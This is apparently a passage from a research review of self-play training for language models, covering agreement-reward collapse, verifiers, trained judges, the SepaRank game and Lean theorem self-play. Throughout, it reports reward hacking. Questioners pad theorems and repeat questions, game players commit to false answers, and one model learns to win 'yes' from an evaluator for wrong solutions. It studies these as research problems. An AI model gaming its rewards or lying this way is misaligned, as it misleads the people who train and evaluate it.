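An answerer rewarded for agreement among its attempts can settle on a wrong answer. Once all sixteen attempts agree, each earns the full point, so training has no differences in reward to learn from. Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the answerer's true accuracy from its agreement reward. The gap is near 0 when the attempts agree on right answers and near 1 when they agree on wrong ones. In both ungated Python runs with an unchecked answerer, it reached about 1 within roughly 200 training steps.

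A checked answerer gains nothing by agreeing on a wrong answer, but the ungated runs with a checked answerer still collapsed because their training pool contained ambiguous programs. The output of such a program can change each time it is executed, so a prediction that is correct once can be wrong the next time, and the answerer learns nothing about reasoning from the reward.

The artificial language separates these two routes. Its 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and a simple "if", can't produce ambiguous outputs. The two ungated runs with a checked answerer stayed close to their starting accuracy, while the two with an unchecked answerer fell well below it. Agreement on wrong answers therefore doesn't depend on Python's quirks, but the collapse of checked answerers does. The test had only 150 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The fall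 to 18 per cent is large enough to be convincing despite that margin, but the gated runs' rise to between 60 and 63 per cent is weaker evidence of learning.

Among the ungated Python runs with an unchecked answerer, the one with the checked questioner collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a questioner with access to the true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the answerer's attempts converge faster, but nothing ensures that they converge on the right answer. With the gate, the same pair of rewards reached 67 per cent, so the questioner's access to the truth does no harm by itself.

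The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two runs differed in speed but ended with nearly the same scores. In the artificial language, the final scores are evidence against the explanation, with 38 per cent for the checked questioner and 18 for the unchecked one. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs.

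### How strict the gate has to be

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the bad programs through the gate, in Python runs where both rewards were unchecked. Late-training accuracy was 67.4 per cent with no leak, 66.8 per cent with a 5 per cent leak, and 65.1 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but only 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak.

The damage started earlier than these scores suggest. At a leak of only 5 per cent, the gap between agreement and true accuracy during training had already jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. The collapse took much longer to show in a broader test average that included other tasks. That average was 32.9 at a 40 per cent leak, slightly above its starting value of 31.3, and fell below that value only at 70 per cent. Someone watching only the broad average would have thought the model wasn't improving much and missed that it had lost the skill it was practising.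 The training gap is a better warning, but measuring it requires the true answers, which aren't available in a game without a checker.

Loosening the gate later didn't help either. In one run the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for the strict run. Some of this gap may be chance, since a run with the same leak from the first step ended at 66.8 per cent.

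Strictly filtering questions doesn't keep the questioner inventive. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of its programs entered the pool, and learning stalled once the answerer had used up the programs already there. Admitting up to 20 per cent of the bad programs didn't increase the supply. Pu and colleagues blame the shortage on the requirement that questions match the answerer's level, and suggest adding outside questions from time to time.

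Even when the answerer is unchecked, the gate in these experiments still checks each question by running its program. This makes it fairly certain that a right output exists, though the gate never gives that output to the answerer. Counting votes, as *R-Zero* does, can't establish that a right output exists. For questions in ordinary language, the evidence for a right answer has to come from somewhere other than the answerer's own attempts.

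### Evidence from outside the answerer

Researchers have tried four main sources of such evidence. The firmer the evidence, the fewer subjects it covers:

| Source | What it decides | Subjects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Whether a program provably meets its specification | Software and mathematics in a formal language | Many invalid questions, and some correct answers rejected |
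| Exact solver | The best value that a set of equations allows | Linear and integer optimisation problems | A separate solver, and a reward built for one kind of problem |
| Several answerers | Whether different models give the same answer | Questions with short answers that a program can compare | About three times the computing time for the reward |
| Trained judge | Which answer seems better | Almost anything, including writing and advice | A ready-made judge to start from, and further training for it |

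Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, use formal verification for programs written in Rust. The questioner writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The answerer writes the program with a proof, and a verifier called Verus accepts it only if the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Verus can reject a correct program, so Wilf and colleagues train the answerer on accepted programs and don't penalise it for rejected ones.

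Most of the benefit came from the verifier, Verus. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on an initial set of problems solved 11.0 per cent of a separate set of 78. With generated questions added, it solved 25.3 per cent. When Wilf and colleagues trained it on every attempt, including those Verus had rejected, it solved 11.3 per cent, so unverified practice barely helped.

The main experiment took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. Only 47.7 per cent of the questioner's distinct specifications were valid. A quick check removed the invalid ones before the answerer tried them. Without it, the answerer's attempts would have needed more than twice as much computing.

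A verifier can't check whether a specification is worth meeting. If a specification asks only for a sorted list, a program that replaces every item with zero passes. A questioner that earned a point for every failure could write specifications that no program can meet. Instead of training the questioner by reinforcement, Wilf and colleagues show it earlier problems, labelled by how often the answerer solved them, and ask for new ones at a given level. This gives loose control over difficulty. The answerer succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at the "easy" questions and 36 per cent at the "hard" ones.

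*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses optimisation problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most from limited labour and materials. The questioner writes a problem both in words and as equations, with code to solve them. A separate program, Gurobi, solves the equations exactly. The answerer sees only the words and has to reconstruct the equations and write its own code. Its answer counts as correct if it is within 1 per cent of Gurobi's.

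The questioner earns nothing if the solver Gurobi can't find an optimal value for its problem, and only a limited reward if the questioner's own code gets a different value. Otherwise, it earns more for problems whose constraints interact, with the target level of interaction based on the problems that the answerer currently solves about half the time. After 15 rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 81.6 per cent across six tests, compared with 59.9 for the standard Qwen3-8B. The best specialised competing model, trained on 50,000 annotated examples, averaged 83.9. Replacing the questioner's detailed reward with a pass-or-fail one lowered the average to 76.7.

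But Gurobi solves only the equations, so it can't detect when they don't match the story. If the story requires at least 40 chairs and the equations allow at most 40, an answerer that reads the story correctly is marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues discard any problem that no attempt solves, which should remove many of these mismatches, along with some sound problems that are very hard. Their method covers only problems with linear formulas, with or without whole-number variables, and they leave other kinds to future work.

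Most subjects have neither a verifier nor a solver, but a second model is nearly always available. *Beyond Uncertainty* keeps most of the *R-Zero* method and adds a reward for disagreement among three answerers: two copies of one model, sampled with different amounts of randomness, and a smaller model from another family. Each answers a question ten times, and the reward compares each answerer's most common answer. It is 0 if all three match, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. A confident mistake earns the questioner nothing under *R-Zero*, but here it earns a reward if the second model disagrees.

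The gains were small. After one round, the average on three sets of competition maths rose from 44.35 to 45.69 per cent, while the score on routine word problems fell from 89.99 to 89.39. On the 500-problem set, the improvement is six problems. The extra models change only the questioner's reward, so the answerer still trains on majority votes. The questioner would also still get a reward for the sock question, because three models that each guess between two colours disagree three times in four.

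Yu and colleagues instead add a small amount of human-written data. Their questioner is given up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and their answerer trains on those examples as well as on generated questions. With 1 per cent of a set of 232,000 human questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1 on nine tests, and with 5 per cent it averaged 56.7, compared with 53.7 for *R-Zero*. The generated questions still have majority-vote labels, so the human answers reduce the proportion of wrong labels in the training data but don't correct them.

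None of these methods can grade a letter of complaint or a piece of advice, because neither has a single right answer. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use an existing model with 8 billion parameters as a judge to score each answer. The answerer's reward is its score, and the questioner's reward rises as the answerer's average score falls. The researchers argue that a fixed judge soon becomes useless because the answerer improves until the judge can no longer tell a good answer from a better one, so they train the judge too.

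Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of replies and infer which reply is better from how the models produced them. Training the judge on its own scores would only reinforce its biases. In some pairs, the answerer's reply ranks above the questioner's reply to the same task, because only the answerer is trained to answer well. In others, a reply that the models assembled from smaller subtasks ranks above one that the answerer wrote in a single attempt.

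These assumptions held up unevenly. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the replies independently. Opus preferred the answerer's reply to the questioner's 87.9 per cent of the time in the first round and about 66 per cent later on. It preferred the assembled reply only 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round, so about four in five of those pairs trained the judge on the wrong order. It preferred the assembled reply in more than half of the comparisons from the fourth round, and in 70 to 80 per cent later.

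Over ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on open-ended tests rose from 9.6 to 20.8 when the judge was also trained, and to 16.4 when the judge stayed fixed. On tests with checkable answers, it rose from 44.9 to 54.4 with a trained judge and to 52.7 with a fixed one. Training the judge therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the gain on open-ended tests and less than a fifth of the gain on tests with checkable answers. In the same comparison, *R-Zero* and *G-Zero* peaked after two rounds.

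Even with a judge, the questioner has an incentive to write garbled or impossible tasks, because any answerer replies to them poorly and poor replies earn the questioner more reward. Chu and colleagues penalise repeated and badly formatted tasks, and they train the answerer only on the tasks where its scores vary most. If every reply to a garbled or impossible task scores equally badly, that selection keeps the task out of the answerer's training, but the questioner is still rewarded for writing it.

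## Can questions be scored without a judge?

Programs can check answers in only a few subjects, and judges make mistakes. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, argue that judges will become less useful as models improve, because a judge must be at least as capable as the models it grades and hard for them to manipulate. Their game, SepaRank, has no judge and rewards a questioner for dividing a group of answerers, whether or not anyone can tell which of them is right.

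The idea comes from exam design, where a few well-chosen questions can provide most of the information needed to rank people. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, reports predicting the models' performance from only 1 to 3 per cent of the questions. In SepaRank, finding questions that separate the players is part of the contest.

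### How a round works

Every model takes one turn as questioner in each round, and each turn has four steps:

1. The questioner writes a yes/no question and commits to one of the two answers without showing it to the others.
2. Five answerers, drawn from the other players, each report the probability that the committed answer is "yes".
3. The questioner earns more the further apart the five reports are. The measure is their variance, the average squared distance from their mean.
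4. Each answerer loses the squared distance between its report and the committed answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. This is the Brier score, and lower is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an answerer does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate. An answerer that reports 0.8 loses 0.04 if the committed answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". One that reports 0.5 loses 0.25 either way.

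The questioner's reward is four times the variance of the answerers' reports, so that it runs from 0 to 1, according to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, arxiviq's summary of the paper. If all five answerers report 0.5, the variance is zero and the questioner earns nothing. If two report 1 and three report 0, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) ÷ 5 = 0.24, the highest that five reports can give.

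To rank the players, Han and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations each of a model's two results in a round lies from the field's average. They average these two scores and add the averages across rounds.

### Why a secret should earn nothing

In a two-player duel, a questioner can earn a high reward by asking about a secret, such as "Is the number I am thinking of odd?", even if it must supply its own answer. In SepaRank, sensible answerers all report a probability of 0.5 for such a question, so the questioner gets no reward. A trapdoor problem also earns nothing in SepaRank, for the same reason. If the questioner multiplies two huge primes and asks about a digit of the smaller one, no answerer can work it out, and all of them should report the same probabilities.

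The protection comes from asking for probabilities. If the five answerers instead had to choose "yes" or "no" and each tossed a coin, the variance of their choices would average 0.20, not far below the maximum of 0.24. In the trial, one questioner asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that it couldn't reliably recall the digit and reported a probability of about 0.5.

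The argument assumes that more capable models are at least as well calibrated as weaker ones, meaning that their reported probabilities match how often they are right. If so, sufficiently capable answerers will agree on the probabilities for any question that capability doesn't help with. But a panel may include less capable answerers. When Phan and colleagues tested leading models on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, every model gave wrong answers with high confidence, with calibration errors above 70 per cent. Newer models seem better calibrated. Han and colleagues found that the strong models in their trial usually leaned towards the correct answer and were willing to hedge, while GPT-4o-mini leaned the wrong way 40 per cent of the time and was still confident. Its average loss was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 0.5.

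A few overconfident answerers are enough to make a secret profitable:

| Question | Five reports | Variance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sum, everyone sure | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret, everyone calibrated | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret, one answerer overconfident | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Secret, two overconfident in opposite directions | 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
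| Hard question, two know and three admit they don't | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Trick question, two know and three are sure of the wrong answer | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The questions in the last two rows each expose a gap in three answerers, but the trick question earns four times as much because those answerers don't realise they are wrong. Good calibration therefore removes the reward for secrets but also reduces the reward for many genuine gaps. A gap that all five answerers share earns nothing, whether they all report 0.5 or all make the same confident mistake.

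Several questions from the trial are trick questions. One asks whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana), and another asks whether Windsor, in Canada, lies farther south than Detroit (it does). These are fair questions with definite answers, and they catch a model that answers from a general impression.

### Eleven models, ten games

Han and colleagues ran the game with 11 models from five companies. The models played ten games of 20 rounds in each of two versions, for about 2,200 questions per version. In the program version, the questioner wrote a short Python program that returns 0 or 1, and the researchers ran it twice to check that the result was the same. In the plain-question version, the questioner could ask anything in up to 2,000 characters. No model had tools, and each ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, to save money.

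In both versions, GPT-5.5 came first, GPT-5.4 second and GPT-4o-mini last. For the program version, arxiviq gives total scores of 12.9 ± 1.5 for GPT-5.5, 9.7 ± 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 ± 2.8 for the third-placed Qwen 3.7-Max. The gap between the first two is probably real there, but in the plain-question version it was small enough to be chance, and Han and colleagues could not separate many of the models with neighbouring scores.

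The ranking also correlated with 13 existing benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, to 0.95 for Winogrande, a test of common sense. The correlation with the benchmarks' average was 0.94.

Han and colleagues call their confidence intervals wide and their results preliminary, because cost limited the number of runs. They also tested only 11 models, so a measured correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.98, and 0.61 with anything from almost zero to nearly 0.9. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. Ranking models that are close in ability or beyond human level is harder, and agreement with human-written benchmarks can't show whether SepaRank does that.

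Some low rankings also had little to do with ability. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, but improved in a follow-up test that let the models reason at length. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-best Brier score in the program version but finished fifth, according to arxiviq, because its questions hardly separated the answerers. It wrote explanatory comments in 92 per cent of its programs, and 70 per cent of them narrated the computation, which helped the answerers. Xu and colleagues found that setting and solving questions are partly separate skills. A score that weights them equally, as SepaRank's does, doesn't distinguish a model that can't write questions that separate the answerers from one that is too helpful to write them.

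### False commitments

The questioner's reward depends only on the reports, so the questioner loses nothing by committing to an answer it knows is false. In the program version, 87 per cent of committed answers matched what the program returned, and this share didn't change as the games went on. But questions with a false committed answer earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones on average. If the other 13 per cent of answers were all false, those questions earned about a quarter of the questioners' total reward.

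GPT-5.5, the winner, also committed to false answers most often, 41 per cent of the time according to arxiviq. One of its programs relied on how Python compares the special value "not a number", which doesn't equal itself. A list containing that value can equal itself, because Python first checks whether the items are the same object. GPT-5.5 committed to the program's true result in one game and a false one in another.

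Han and colleagues suggest that lying separates answerers who work out the program's result from those who expect a trick. Suppose a program plainly returns 1 and its author is known to lie 41 per cent of the time. A trusting answerer reports 1 and loses 0.41 on average, while one that knows the author's record reports 0.59 and loses 0.24. With two trusting answerers and three informed ones, the variance of their reports is 0.04, so a trivial program that should earn nothing earns 0.16.

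This can't fully explain the factor of 2.4. The answerers report without seeing the committed answer, so a lie can't change their reports on that question, only what they expect later. Some of the false commitments were probably mistakes on programs that were hard for everyone, including the questioner. If arxiviq's figure is right, GPT-5.5 also wrote more than a quarter of the false commitments, and its questions might have earned more than average anyway.

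Answerers can defend themselves against a lying questioner if they know who is asking. In the follow-up test, where answerers could see the questioner's name, one player asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max treated this player as unpredictable and reported 0.5, which guaranteed a loss of 0.25. If every answerer does the same, the liar earns nothing. Han and colleagues mention visible names only for this test, which suggests that answerers in the main trial had less chance to use a player's record.

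In the program version, a simpler fix would have been to score the answerers against each program's actual output, since the researchers already ran the programs. Plain questions have no such output, so the answerers can only be scored against the committed answer.

### Questions about the players

Without a judge, nobody can reject a badly formed question, and Han and colleagues don't require questions to have an objective answer. One questioner listed five of the players' pseudonyms and asked whether "your player name" was among them, so the true answer depends on who is reading. If two of the five answerers are on the list and each answers for itself, the variance is 0.24, the maximum, although the question tests no ability. In the follow-up test, GPT-5.5 worked out that the player called Judy committed to an answer to such a question according to whether the statement was true of Judy,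 and it predicted her answer from that.

In another question, the questioner, Erin, asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 equals 5, and that she had committed "no" as her answer to this question. If she committed "no", the second statement is true and the right answer is "yes". If she committed "yes", both statements are false and the right answer is "no". Her committed answer is wrong either way, so the answerers can only guess what she chose.

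Answerers also earned points by learning a questioner's habits. A player called Dave repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025, always committing "yes", and once asked the same about 2026 and committed "yes" again. Kimi K2.7 inferred that Dave said "yes" to such questions regardless of the truth and reported 1, which was good forecasting but doesn't measure its knowledge.

According to arxiviq, duplicates also rose from 3 per cent of plain questions in the first five rounds to 20 per cent in the last five, because players can see past rounds and reuse questions that worked. A novelty rule like *SKATE*'s might help if it covered all players' questions.

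### Thirty questions in one

A questioner can also enlarge a small difference between answerers, which Han and colleagues call probability amplification. Suppose one answerer is right about a certain kind of statement 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, so that they give a single true statement probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. The questioner can join 30 such statements and ask whether all of them are true. If the answerers' chances on each statement are independent, the first gives the combined statement a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, and the second 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. The variance between the two answers rises from 0.0004 to 0.069.

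Han and colleagues warn that enough parts can push even a tiny difference towards the maximum spread. Joining statements with "and" doesn't always go that far. In this example, the gap between the two reports peaks at about 0.54, with around 40 parts, then shrinks as both reports fall towards zero.

They reply that such questions may be legitimate, because getting every part right can take more reasoning, knowledge or computation. They also saw no model use the strategy. The first reply is partly right, because in long work it matters whether a model makes one error or five in every 100 steps. But the 30-part question shows nothing about the answerer that its parts didn't, and the questioner can keep writing more like it from the same material, just as it can keep adding digits to a multiplication. The second reply is weak evidence, because the models played 20 rounds from instructions, without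 being trained on the reward.

### Favouring strong answerers

A questioner can earn a high reward every round by separating the weakest models from the rest, which doesn't help to rank the best ones. To discourage this, Han and colleagues propose choosing answerers using weights based on their scores so far, so that strong models are chosen more often. arxiviq reports that the trial updated the weights every five rounds, so only three updates can affect play in a 20-round game.

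Reweighting should also reduce the reward for secrets, because weak and overconfident answerers appear less often. It does less to reduce lying, because the weights depend on a model's success in both roles, so a questioner that benefits from false commitments also gains weight as an answerer. Reweighting may even increase the incentive for probability amplification, because strong answerers differ less and a questioner needs some way to enlarge the differences.

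Han and colleagues also suggest a version in which two questioners each ask the same panel a question, and the one whose question divides the panel more wins the round. A new model could then join without restarting the whole tournament. Questioners would still be rewarded for dividing the panel, so a misleading question could win as easily as a hard one.

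## How do questioners exploit difficulty rewards in long training runs?

In SepaRank nobody checks the questions, so a badly formed one can win. In formal mathematics, by contrast, players can write theorems and proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks them step by step. The compiler never accepts a wrong proof, so neither player can benefit from a grading error. But a questioner can still earn a high reward with a theorem that is valid, hard and useless.

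Suppose the questioner has a theorem that if x² = 5x − 6, then x is 2 or 3. It can lengthen the conclusion to "x is 2 or 3, or x² is 49, or x + 10 is 4". Adding "or" and any other claim to a true statement keeps it true, so the questioner doesn't risk making the theorem false. The proof may become harder to find, because the answerer has to work out which alternatives matter, but the longer theorem teaches nothing that the short one didn't. If the solve rate falls, the questioner's reward rises.

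In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw a questioner drift towards theorems like this during an unusually long training run. They added a third role to stop it.

### A questioner, an answerer and a Guide

They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, mostly competition and textbook problems that software had translated into Lean. Translation errors can make a theorem false, so they first removed any theorems that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove. All three roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

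In each round, the answerer attempts every target eight times. For each target that it has never solved, the questioner (the paper's "Conjecturer") reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it. The answerer attempts the new theorem eight times too. It then trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it solved in half of its attempts or fewer. The third model, the Guide, scores each new theorem, and the questioner's reward is a product:

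reward = difficulty × Guide score

The difficulty factor follows the *Absolute Zero* rule, so it equals 1 − s, or zero if all eight attempts fail. It is also zero if the theorem is among the 30 per cent that the answerer solved most often in that round.

The Guide reads the target and the new theorem and gives three marks. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, with 5 for a theorem that would make the target much easier and 0 for a copy of the target or something both trivial and unrelated. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and measures how tangled the conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions that the proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The score is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy) and ranges from 0 to 8. It is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4, as it is for conclusions such as several unrelated claims joined by "or".

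Because the factors multiply, a theorem that gets zero on either earns nothing. If they were added, a hopelessly tangled theorem could still collect the difficulty part. These made-up examples use the paper's formula, before the researchers rescale each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1:

| New theorem | Solved, of 8 | Difficulty | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and clear, hard | 1 | 0.875 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 6.1 |
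| Useful and clear, medium | 4 | 0.5 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated but clear, hard | 1 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Related, but a chain of unrelated alternatives | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful and clear, never solved | 0 | 0 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0 |

The third row is a weak point. Clarity alone is worth three points, so a hard theorem unrelated to the target can earn as much as a useful one of medium difficulty.

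### What happened without the Guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and rewarded difficulty alone, the share of new theorems with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80 per cent, compared with below 10 per cent in the target set. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the target set's values.

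The two questioners also responded differently to the same unsolved target problem about the sides of a triangle. Late in training, the guided one wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural first case in a proof. The unguided one wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives.

The unguided questioner also produced far more theorems that the answerer could sometimes solve. This gave the answerer more to train on, but it still solved fewer targets. The number of questions in the right range of difficulty is therefore a poor measure of a questioner, although most difficulty rewards are designed to increase it.

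To compare methods over the long run, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once and projected the level at which it would flatten out:

| Version | Questioner sees the unsolved target | Questioner trained | Guide | Projected solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | 65.5% |
| Frozen questioner | Yes | No | No | Below "No Guide", above plain training |
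| Questioner not shown targets | No | Yes | No | No better than plain training |
| Plain reinforcement learning | No questioner | | | The full method's is 7 per cent higher |

The version that hid the targets is the clearest case of questions that were valid and hard but useless. Its questioner wrote many theorems that the answerer found difficult, and the compiler checked every proof, but the answerer was no better at the targets than if it had practised only on them.

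The frozen questioner failed for a different reason. The answerer soon mastered the kind of theorem the questioner wrote, useful practice ran short, and the method turned back into plain reinforcement learning. In this experiment, a questioner that exploited its reward was still more useful than a frozen one. Freezing the questioner is the simplest way to prevent that exploitation, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, used a fixed questioner.

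Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning therefore came from showing the questioner the unsolved targets and training it, not from the Guide. The Guide itself added 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems, and this figure is uncertain. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the projection varied by 1.1 per cent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. When they dropped the last 30 per cent of the run, the projection fell by 1.6 per cent. The guided version was, however, ahead at every point of the run, and its 7 per cent advantage over plain training is much larger than either of these changes.

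Other comparisons support the method as a whole. Plain training left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million attempted proofs, and the full method solved almost 10 per cent of those in 8 million. After about a million attempts, it also overtook *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a system built on a similar plan. After 6.3 million, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solved with four attempts at each. That last comparison favours the smaller model, because it had practised on these same theorems for many rounds.

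Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that the answerer solved. As the answerer got closer to solving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. The researchers take this as a sign that the theorems helped, but an answerer improving for any other reason would also start to solve more of the simpler theorems related to a target.

### Other exploits and their patches

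Other training methods have run into different exploits, and most have a specific patch:

| Exploit | Patch | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate questions | Deduct the share of the batch that has similar wording | Huang and colleagues, *G-Zero* |
| Padding with extra words | Deduct for length | *G-Zero* |
| Malformed questions | Check the format and give no reward if it is wrong | Lu and colleagues, *D²Evo* |
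| A wrong or non-unique committed answer | Require a model to find the answer in the questioner's own documents | Lu and colleagues |
| Copies of the theorem that the questioner started from | Reduce the reward for overlap with it | *CompassPlay* |
| Programs with unstable output, which can make training collapse | Data gate | Pu and colleagues |

A questioner can avoid the penalty for near-duplicate questions and still repeat itself. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked *R-Zero*, Huang and colleagues' method, over five rounds. The penalty kept falling, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But GPT-4o, which compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, judged 71 per cent to be repeats at first and 84 per cent later. The penalty compared questions only within one batch, so the questioner could reuse ideas from earlier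 batches. It also compared wording, so a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits didn't count as a repeat of one about the wheels of cars. By the fifth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average had fallen from a peak of 49.1 to 42.9, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

Li and colleagues kept a record of all accepted questions and reduced the questioner's reward when a new question resembled any of them. To compare methods rather than wording, they had a coding model turn each question into a short Python program and measured how similar the programs were. The maths average then rose in every round and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the record and 50.5 without the programs. The new penalty reduced repetition, but GPT-4o still judged 53 per cent of the final questions to be repeats. The penalty also works only for questions that a program can express, which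 excludes much of history and law.

Theorems in Lean can also differ in wording but cover similar mathematics. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the theorems that Dong and Ma's system generated clustered around a few topics even when the starting theorems were diverse. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network and propose that the questioner choose new ones that spread its output across the network. Their proposal is theoretical and addresses the drift towards artificially complex theorems that Bailey and colleagues observed.

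### A few human examples as an anchor

Yu and colleagues found another way a variety measure can mislead. They counted the different word pairs in *R-Zero*'s questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more different pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length rather than to a need for deeper reasoning.

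Their own method, *R-Few*, keeps the *R-Zero* reward and gives the questioner a few human-written examples, only as part of its input. Even so, the length and variety of its questions stayed steady while their difficulty rose. Bailey and colleagues had a similar result when they showed their questioner the unsolved targets. In both cases, giving the questioner real material to start from seems to have provided much of the benefit that people usually expect from a better reward.

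Training the questioner still helped once it had the examples. When Yu and colleagues left it untrained, the 8-billion-parameter model's maths average fell from 71.0 to 68.0. Examples from one subject mostly improved the answerer's scores in that subject, which gives researchers some control over what it learns but could leave other subjects unexplored. The score gains are weaker evidence for the anchor than the steady question length is, because the answerer also trained on the human examples.

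*D²Evo* updates the questioner's examples at the start of each training round. It picks real questions that the current answerer solves at a middling rate, so that the questioner doesn't keep imitating questions that have become easy.

### Format checks and wrong answers

Search Self-Play, the method of Lu and colleagues, first runs the checks that need the least compute. It rejects a question if it is empty, very short or outside the required markers, if it contains its own answer, or if the questioner never used the search engine. The remaining questions go to the validity filter, where a model must find the committed answer in the questioner's documents. The share of questions that passed both stages rose from almost none to about half during training.

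A failed question earns nothing. When Lu and colleagues deducted 0.1 instead, training collapsed. Yu and colleagues also deduct points for invalid questions, but their training stayed stable. One difference is that they first trained the questioner to follow the format. Deductions may be safe when failures are rare, but harmful when almost every question fails because the questioner has no good behaviour to fall back on.

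The validity filter has its own loophole, and "Temptations singer" is only one example. If the questioner's search turns up five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model with the five biographies can answer easily, but nobody without them can know which five people the question means. The unrelated documents that Lu and colleagues mix in make this trick less reliable, since one of them may describe someone born earlier. Four unrelated documents worked best. With none, the average score was 1.5 points lower on general questions and 3.4 lower on questions that link several facts. With seven, it was 2.2 and 5.7 points lower, probably because the extra documents led the filter to reject sound questions.

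The filter depends on a model's reading, so training can push the questioner towards whatever that model accepts. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* describes a follow-up that constrains the questioner earlier by making it build each question from a network of linked facts. This leaves less room for incoherent or unanswerable questions, and the questions still became harder during training.

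### Can the questioner game the Guide?

The Guide is also a model whose judgment the questioner learns to satisfy. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions by hand, telling it to mark down flaws they had found in theorems from a long test run. The final instructions therefore describe the "or" conclusions almost exactly, and the two measures that improved most, the share of "or" conclusions and their length, are close to what the instructions penalise. The experiment is good evidence that a model can enforce a known rule for 200 rounds, but much weaker evidence that the Guide would catch a trick nobody had seen when its instructions were written.

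The Guide stayed fixed during the run, so the questioner could learn to exploit it. Its only training was on 2,048 examples of correctly formatted scores, because the original model followed the format only 54.7 per cent of the time. The most likely trick would be a theorem that has a short conclusion and sounds relevant, perhaps because it borrows the target theorem's terms, but doesn't help prove the target. The Guide scores usefulness by reading the theorem and gets no information about whether the answerer went on to solve the target.

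Nothing in the results suggests that the questioner exploited its reward. The Guide's average score started high and stayed high, while the answerer kept solving new targets. But a score that starts high has little room to rise, so it would be a poor way to detect exploitation.

Results with other model judges are less reassuring. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model rewarded according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions, such as whether they were correct. Its accuracy improved at first, but late in a much longer run it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Including the true answer in as few as 1 per cent of the evaluator's prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also avoided it but did not fix the evaluator's weakness. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026)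 similarly warns that training can over-optimise any learned stand-in for the real goal.

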